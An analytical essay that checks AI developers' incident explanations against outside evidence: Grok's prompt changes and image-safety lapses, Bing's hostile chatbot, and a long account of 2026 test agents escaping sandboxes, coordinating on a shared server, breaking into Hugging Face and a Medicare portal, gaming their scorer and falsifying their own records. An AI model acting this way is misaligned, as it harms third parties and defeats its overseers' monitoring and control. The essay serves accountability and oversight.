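On 15 July, a few days after the apology, xAI explained two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When a user asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When a user asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement and links to the new prompt, which requires answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

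xAI's account of why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views is one of its better ones. In it, xAI describes a specific behaviour users had complained about, says why it happened and shows the words it added to the prompt in response. Outsiders can confirm that the prompt changed, and can test whether Grok still searches for Musk's views by asking for its opinion on disputed subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's claim but no such test.

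### November 2025: praise for Musk

In November, Grok began praising Musk so extravagantly that users competed to find the most ridiculous example. It called him "the single greatest person in modern history" and said he would be a better communist than Stalin. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" (wording a request to make a model misbehave) had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me".

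Some users were plainly baiting Grok, for example by asking how Musk compares with Stalin as a communist, but even those questions didn't require it to answer in Musk's favour. The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* (2025) found that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that Musk didn't explain how apparently straightforward questions could be adversarial.

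Someone again deleted many of the posts, which makes it harder to count how many followed a loaded question. Researchers could ask Grok and other chatbots identically worded questions that compare Musk with several other famous people. If Grok favoured Musk far more than the other chatbots did, users' wording could not be the whole explanation.

In July, xAI said it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". If Musk was right that users manipulated Grok in November, that repair had not prevented abuse in general. xAI may have been referring only to antisemitic replies in July, but it did not say so.

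Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions, so another possible cause is that the model still treated him as someone it should side with. Nobody appears to have tested whether the two behaviours are connected.

### Sexualised images of real people

The best outside tests of an xAI repair come from the last case, which is not political. In December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on X to alter photographs of women, and some of children, so that they appeared undressed or barely clothed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), xAI also called the lapse "isolated".

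It is not always clear whether xAI or the chatbot wrote such posts, because xAI published its July apology through the same account that posts the chatbot's automatic replies. A reply that the model generated about its own safeguards would be no better as evidence than its claims in May about its prompt. Whether xAI or the model wrote the word, "isolated" is a poor description of what Fatimah calls use "on a mass scale".

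By 9 January, X users needed a paid subscription to make or edit images with Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription.

X announced stronger measures on 14 January. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) says the measures would stop all users from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing" such as bikinis. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Musk invited people to try to break the moderation, according to TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images* (2026).

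In the same week, The Guardian's *X still allowing users to post sexualised images generated by Grok* reported that a standalone version, Grok Imagine, still removed the clothes from images of senior female politicians when asked. Users could then post the results on X.

Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported on 21 January that the research organisation AI Forensics had also found Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals. Most of the Grok content that AI Forensics analysed from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That figure alone doesn't contradict X's announcement, which concerned images of real people rather than all sexual images, so the finding about individuals is more relevant.

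Nine Reuters reporters then tried dozens of prompts. They found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but that the chatbot still produced them on request. It did so even when reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would find the pictures humiliating, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X and xAI didn't answer detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

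The fix therefore worked only where the public could see it. In X's defence, parts of its announcement referred specifically to the Grok account and to Grok on X, but readers could easily have missed the distinction, especially as the measures were supposed to cover every user.

Regulators' early reactions are not evidence that the repair worked, because an official can welcome a promise without having tested it. The British media regulator Ofcom called the January measures "a welcome development" but kept its formal investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, and the European Commission announced an inquiry on 26 January, according to LexisNexis.

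### Verdicts

| Incident | Claim by xAI, X or Musk | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users found the line before xAI explained it | Confirmed |
| February 2025 | An employee added the line without asking, and Musk was not involved | Only Babuschkin's posts support this; internal records could test it | Untested |
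| May 2025 | A prompt change caused the "white genocide" replies | The sudden start, unrelated questions and quick end fit; a researcher in 404 Media had already suspected it | Confirmed |
| May 2025 | The change was unauthorised and bypassed review | xAI did not name the person or publish the records | Untested |
| May 2025 | The same change caused the reply doubting the Holocaust death toll | NPR links the two, but The Decoder says xAI had not clarified this | Untested |
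| May 2025 | The public would be able to review every prompt change | A line that xAI blamed in July is missing from the published history | Contradicted |
| May 2025 | Constant monitoring would allow faster responses | The bot stayed live for 16 hours in July, at least three of them after staff noticed | Qualified |
| July 2025 | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | xAI later blamed its own instructions, and some replies were unprompted | Qualified |
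| July 2025 | An update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July caused the antisemitic replies | Ha reported antisemitic replies the day before | Qualified |
| July 2025 | Three old lines were the main culprits | xAI gave no results from its tests | Untested |
| July 2025 | xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse | Outsiders can't see the code; Musk himself reported manipulation in November | Qualified |
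| July 2025, Grok 4 | xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok relying on Musk's views | Willison links to the new wording | Confirmed |
| November 2025 | Adversarial prompting caused the praise for Musk | Some users baited Grok, but many questions were open-ended | Qualified |
| January 2026 | The lapse in image safeguards was "isolated" | Fatimah describes use on a mass scale | Contradicted |
| January 2026 | New measures stop all users from making sexualised edits of real people | Reuters found that the public account had improved but the chatbot still complied | Qualified |

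## Accounts of the 2026 agent break-ins and the outside reviews of them

Grok misbehaved in public, so users could compare xAI's explanations with what they had seen. No user could watch the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents in testing or training entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. But some of those organisations kept logs, and after the largest break-in, OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' records.

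### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet and apart from other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped their sandboxes broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

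Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and it published a first account the next day. It added to that account on 28 and 29 July and gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research released a joint report the same day.

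The table shows how long OpenAI took to tell the public about the main events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on a shared server | 5 August |
| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | By 26 August |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue | By 26 August |
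| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server | By 26 August |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | By 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 21 July |

OpenAI's first account, which it called preliminary, did not mention that its agents had broken out of their limits before the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Investigations take time, but OpenAI already had evidence of this. Staff had opened a security incident over the server on 5 July, more than two weeks before the account appeared.

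### What OpenAI later changed

In the first account, OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". Its engineers had designed the environment that way, but according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May, and a month later agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server that was supposed to limit their access.

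Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the alert that started OpenAI's response came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. According to the technical report, this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

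Hugging Face then helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI's staff had found some Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this exchange as his favourite detail of the Black Hat talk. The first account credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems, but gave readers little reason to think that OpenAI had learned of its own role this way.

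On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT‑5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July, it corrected its description of the second model, saying that it was a research prototype never intended for release. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This statement is narrow, because the technical report describes agents from a different unreleased model regaining administrator access to OpenAI's internal server on 19 July. That model belongs to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model.

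It is harder to establish what OpenAI's managers knew. The technical report says that in early July the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But it also says that responders traced an alert on 27 June to a test whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Both statements can be true if the responders didn't tell their leaders, or told them without explaining why it mattered, and internal messages from that week would show which happened.

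The two documents of 26 August judge the early signals differently. The technical report says that the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which is closer to the summary's wording.

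### How many agents took part

The best count of the agents involved comes from the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the height of the attack quickly joined in.

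OpenAI's technical report measures the damage instead. In it, OpenAI says that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's report and the reviewers' report share few measures of scale, so neither can be used to confirm the other's main figures. OpenAI also said that the research prototype drove most of the attack, which is consistent with the reviewers' estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on it and the rest on GPT‑5.6 Sol.

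Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI selected this statement for its own report, so it isn't independent evidence, although Modal could easily object if OpenAI had misquoted it.

### Why the agents attacked

An agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, and investigators infer its motive from the goals in that text. In its first account, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions". Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion.

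In each ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that shows it has succeeded. Within hours of the message board's creation, agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Some had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check whether they had used the required method. The agents spent much of their later work trying to fool this program. They searched Hugging Face mainly for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scoring program worked.

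The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of it checked only the flag, so attacking another company did not improve their test results.

OpenAI's summary contains both explanations. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but later says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI may have taken the second explanation from the reviewers, whose report says that their investigation partly informed OpenAI's, so the agreement between the two documents is weak confirmation. The reviewers' explanation is still better supported, because looking for solutions can't explain why agents that already had the flag kept attacking.

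Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI reported that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. But according to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. If the creators are right, OpenAI's models had probably been getting some correct answers by other means before July, which a scorer that checked only the flag would not have detected.

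Early press coverage was less critical of the agents. Fortune (2026) suggested on 29 July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was working from the victim's logs, which record what an agent did but not its reasoning. In the transcripts published four weeks later, an agent described itself as attacking a third party and called this "arguably unauthorized". Some agents refused to take part for that reason.

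### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI gave three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, six days at its offices. It had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

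The return visits mattered because OpenAI had chosen the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which would make agents look more aggressive than they were on average. The larger batch came from a search for any agent that had used the message board. To check that this batch was nearly complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

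OpenAI also limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the shorter period as the agreed one.) The review excluded the events of May, the company's investigation and repairs, and the break-in to OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The reviewers could not query the research prototype. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the reviewers say it removed nothing else important without their noting it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to check it.

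These terms fall short of what METR had said a proper investigation would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The terms excluded both questions. OpenAI added its own question about whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed, which was reasonable but directed attention to the test and away from the company's decisions.

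The evidence had two further weaknesses. First, at least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The reviewers found only small, obvious falsifications, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. Second, the reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

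Even with these limits, access let the reviewers confirm which models were involved and that the agents had instructions to use only the intended method. Forlini had noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt, and the reviewers partly filled that gap by describing it. They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive and revealed how widely agents had tried to tamper with their own records, which OpenAI's summary did not mention. But nearly all their corrections concerned the agents' conduct, not what OpenAI had known.

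According to the technical report, OpenAI also retained outside security advisers, including the firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers and validate key findings. Without a published report from CrowdStrike, readers can't tell which findings it checked or whether it disagreed with any.

### Whether the repairs would have worked

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that agents given ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later ExploitGym test.

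OpenAI measured both results itself, after the incident. It writes in its summary that, for its review of past runs, it improved its monitor's ability to catch "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident". If the system now in use includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident, but that is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. A fairer test would use an outside team's examples of misbehaviour that OpenAI's engineers had never seen.

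### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour and found that an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reports differ on the date because it was 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI's private account of this incident was fuller than its public one. In September it told reporters that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to a government server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that nothing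 in OpenAI's published account supported this.

OpenAI had already told the government about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the company's 10 September email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. In the email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created "a small test file on the server". OpenAI's public statement was literally true because it used the word "included", but it left out the most serious thing the agent had done.

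OpenAI's claim that it found no evidence of access to patient records has held up so far. Ministers said the same after Services Australia began examining its own logs. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeats several of OpenAI's phrases, so part of the government's early confidence may have come from OpenAI. But the portal mainly offered aggregated statistics, and neither the agency nor ministers reported finding any personal data in the material the agent reached.

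### Who delayed telling whom

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. The company's 26 August summary, which dealt with Hugging Face, did not mention it, and OpenAI did not email Services Australia until two weeks later. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, but nobody has shown that Altman knew of the incident then.

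OpenAI also sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay between June and September, but not the last part of it.

The government then had its own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September, two days after OpenAI published its disclosure framework, a ministerial staffer worried that the company might announce the Medicare incident. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The documents don't show whether OpenAI agreed. If it did, the six-day delay before Albanese's announcement on 24 September was partly the government's choice.

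The government's first account also needs correcting. Albanese named three other public bodies whose websites the agent might have used, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal". But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. That is not normal use of a website, although a failed attempt does little harm.

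*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force. At a hearing on 6 October, OpenAI called its response "not good enough". That admission supports the government's complaint about the delay but does not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to send an email about an incident it had already recorded.

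### What official inquiries have added

Albanese's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Services Australia, the agency that had missed the break-in, helped run the review. Outsiders therefore can't use the review to check either side's account.

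The recommendations may produce better evidence in future. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (Head Topics) adds that the regulator will be able to evaluate models independently, and that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. It also says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

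Senator Fatima Payman's request for the government's correspondence revealed more than the review did. On 23 November, the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which gave the date of OpenAI's internal record and the details of the government's own delays.

The US Federal Trade Commission and Senate have also opened inquiries, but neither seems to have published findings. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more losses of control than it told the public. If a court accepts this, the main fault in OpenAI's public disclosures will be their omissions.

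### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. The first count was incomplete, but it may simply have been early, since companies often find more incidents as they search their records. The dates when the fourth break-in happened and when Anthropic's staff discovered it would show whether the company knew of it by 30 July and withheld it, or found it only in September. In the second case, Anthropic's only fault was to publish before its search was complete, which is better than waiting.

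Google had an incident in May but confirmed it only in September, after a press report. It had given no earlier explanation that could be checked against later evidence. Anyone comparing developers' published accounts in August would have found three break-ins reported by Anthropic and nothing from Google, and might have concluded that Google's tests were safer. The Medicare case was similar until September, except that OpenAI told the victim before the press found out.

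Meta blamed a testing partner's misconfiguration. A wrong setting could explain how an agent reached a real organisation's systems, but not why it entered them. Nor would it show whether Meta had checked the partner's work. An admission from the partner would be strong evidence for Meta's account, because the partner has good reason to dispute a false accusation. The configuration records and the contract between the two companies would be stronger evidence.

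### Verdicts

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" (21 July) | That was the design, but agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a server in June | Qualified |
| OpenAI discovered the activity internally | The alert concerned its own network and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement; Hugging Face helped to make the link | Qualified |
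| The second model was "pre-release" (21 July) | OpenAI said a week later that it had never intended to release it | Contradicted |
| The research prototype drove most of the attack | Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to it | Confirmed |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions | Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly sought information about the scorer | Qualified |
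| OpenAI did not intend the agents' actions | The instructions allowed only the intended method, but staff had seen earlier break-outs and resumed testing | Qualified |
| Leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know of the message board | Responders had traced it on 27 June; no internal messages are public | Untested |
| Current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach | Only OpenAI has run this test | Untested |
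| The Medicare agent accessed aggregate statistics and file names | OpenAI's email, quoted by Information Age, adds program files, settings and a test file written to the server | Qualified |
| OpenAI found no evidence that the Medicare agent accessed patient records | Services Australia and ministers reported none either, though the forensic findings are unpublished | Confirmed |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations (30 July) | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September | Qualified |
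| A testing partner's misconfiguration caused Meta's incident | The configuration records are not public | Untested |

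## Less famous post-mortems

The agent break-ins led to outside reviews, lawsuits and parliamentary questions, so new evidence about OpenAI's account kept emerging for months. Most post-mortems get much less scrutiny. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have each published explanations that people soon stopped arguing about, even when the failure had been front-page news, as with the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

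### Microsoft's long conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine for a limited group of users. Some soon reported that it had insulted and threatened them. It called an Associated Press reporter "one of the most evil and worst people in history".

Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge*, published on 15 February, said that the trouble arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". It gave two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't run into it.

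Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, described the confusion more precisely in a post that Willison quotes. If a user wrote rude or strange things for several turns, the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next message instead of replying. This is plausible because a language model receives a chat as a transcript and continues it. If a user has written "you're wrong" or "you're lying" eight times, the most likely next line may be a ninth accusation, which the software then displays as Bing's answer.

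The Associated Press found that Bing became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, well short of the 15 Microsoft had cited. The worst insults came in a long conversation in which the chatbot grew steadily more hostile. Longer conversations seem to have made the behaviour worse, as Microsoft said, but it could also start in short ones.

Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 a day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings with a stock apology. Because both changes were in place, any improvement in Bing's behaviour would not show that long chats had caused the problem.

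Long chats also don't explain why ChatGPT, which used similar technology, was much less likely than Bing's chatbot to insult people. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the Associated Press that Microsoft had removed guardrails that worked in ChatGPT, though he was inferring this from the chatbot's behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* provides somewhat better evidence. It relays a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT‑4 into Bing without further training. If OpenAI was right, long chats only triggered the misbehaviour, and Microsoft's post left out the deeper cause.

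Microsoft also played down how often this happened. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples" out of about a million "tester previews", according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). But if the problem mainly affected long chats, the bad conversations should be compared with the number of long chats, which he didn't give.

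### What Microsoft had learned in India

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that conversations like these would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin wrote that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022. She said that Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot, and that it had told her nobody would listen if she reported it. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. The customer service representative who answered on the forum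 asked whether the post was about Bing.

Mollman couldn't confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. This hardly matters for Parakhin's claim, because the complaint itself was negative feedback and appeared 11 weeks before the launch. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Scott's remark can still be literally true, since a trial with real users isn't a laboratory, but Microsoft had already run such a trial.

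Accounts differ on which model the Indian users had been talking to. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old name for a feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests had used an unreleased version of GPT‑4. He had also heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft's Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT‑4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the report.

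Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but others have since supported it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation reporting that Microsoft gave Indian users an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the episode "was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* reports that Microsoft has confirmed testing GPT‑4 on Bing in India. If so, Microsoft itself has contradicted Shaw's denial. The 2023 statement about "earlier models" may be true of how the trials began, but it would have led readers to think that the Indian users had tried something much older than the new Bing.

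### ChatGPT's night of nonsense

On the evening of 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with gibberish. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses*, OpenAI acknowledged reports of the problem at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and marked it resolved at 11:14 the next morning.

In a seven-sentence explanation, OpenAI (2024) said that "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for words. More technically, it said, "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". Kernels are small programs that each perform one part of the calculation on GPUs, the chips that run the model. OpenAI didn't say what it had been optimising, which kernels were at fault or how many users got bad answers.

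Even interested readers had trouble working out what this meant. *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether ChatGPT chose the wrong numbers or chose the right ones and looked up the wrong words for them. If the lookup had gone wrong in a consistent way, each nonsense word would always have stood for the same real word, and a reader could have decoded the answers. OpenAI's mention of kernels points to an error in calculating the numbers, in which case the answers could not be decoded this way.

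ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reports another theory from Reddit users, who suspected that OpenAI had changed the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Developers can set it between 0 and 2, and one user described anything over 1.5 as "almost completely unstable".

At temperature 1, the software picks each word using the model's own probabilities. At temperature *T*, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 90%, and 10,000 wrong words share the other 10% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the right word's chance falls to about 17%, and at 2 it falls to about 3%. The answer soon turns into nonsense, even though the model still gives the right word by far the highest probability.

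Gibberish alone therefore can't show which explanation is correct. Someone could have tested them by sending ChatGPT the same short question a hundred times that evening. A higher temperature for everyone would have affected all the answers to a similar degree, whereas a fault on certain machines would have left many answers normal. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and after the repair it was too late to run one.

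OpenAI's notice about another failure, four months later, is a borderline case because most of that failure was an ordinary outage. OpenAI explained in *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) that a fault in its inference engine on 17 June led engineers to return to an earlier version. This overloaded another part of the system, and most requests failed for a time. A separate bug gave users empty replies. OpenAI disclosed more than it had in February, including that its attempted repair had caused further problems. But users' reports can't test this explanation, because the errors and blank answers they saw would look the same whichever component had failed.

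### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model that appear above the search results. People soon shared absurd and sometimes dangerous examples. One repeated the conspiracy theory that the United States has had a Muslim president.

In Google's post-mortem, *AI Overviews*, its head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged some "odd and erroneous overviews" and said there were also "a very large number of faked screenshots". The Decoder reported that she had claimed most of the screenshots were fake, which goes further than her wording. Nobody outside Google has a count that could test either version.

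Search Engine Land quotes Reid as saying that AI Overviews generally don't "make things up in the ways that other LLM products might". Reid attributed their errors to Google misinterpreting the query, misinterpreting a nuance of language on a web page, or not finding much good information. In this explanation, Google played down the possibility that the model had invented facts.

According to Search Engine Roundtable, Reid also wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure differs from an error rate because it leaves out mistakes that break no policy. It also counts unique queries, so a violation that a million people saw for the same query would count once.

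The best outside test came almost two years later. Working for the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches in two rounds, in October 2025 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 between the rounds.

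| Oumi's result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were both correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 40% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. The second row is relevant to Google's explanation because if the linked pages don't contain a fact, the model must have got it elsewhere. It may have used a page that the Overview didn't link, or drawn on its training, as an ordinary chatbot does. Oumi found that about half of all the Overviews contained facts that their sources didn't support.

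In an undated document, Google has since described AI Overviews as "designed to show information supported by high quality web results". Oumi's findings qualify that claim. They are much weaker evidence about May 2024, when Google was using an earlier model and most of the trouble came from unusual searches, which a set of ordinary factual questions doesn't reproduce. Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". The standard for support was also strict, since beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes the newspaper as counting answers whose sources "did not completely support" them.

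Google claimed in 2024 that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages it already showed above its results. That claim remains open because, as The Decoder points out, Oumi didn't compare the Overviews with ordinary search results. It is also unclear whether Google's repairs worked. Maginative's *Google Acknowledges Flaws in AI Search Overviews, Promises Improvements* lists some of the more than a dozen changes Google announced, such as better detection of nonsensical queries and less use of posts by ordinary web users. To test these changes, someone would have had to save a large set of the odd searches in May 2024 and run them again afterwards.

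### The goblins again

OpenAI blamed its models' habit of mentioning goblins on a reward it had used to train the "Nerdy" personality. Outsiders had seen part of the evidence before the company explained the habit. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes a Wired report of 28 April 2026 on the anti-goblin instruction in Codex. The report included a user's complaint that the model kept talking about "gremlins" and "goblins". Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) quotes the instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures".

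The next day, OpenAI listed the same six creatures among the words its models overused. The match supports OpenAI's statement that the habit went beyond goblins, but it provides no evidence about the reward.

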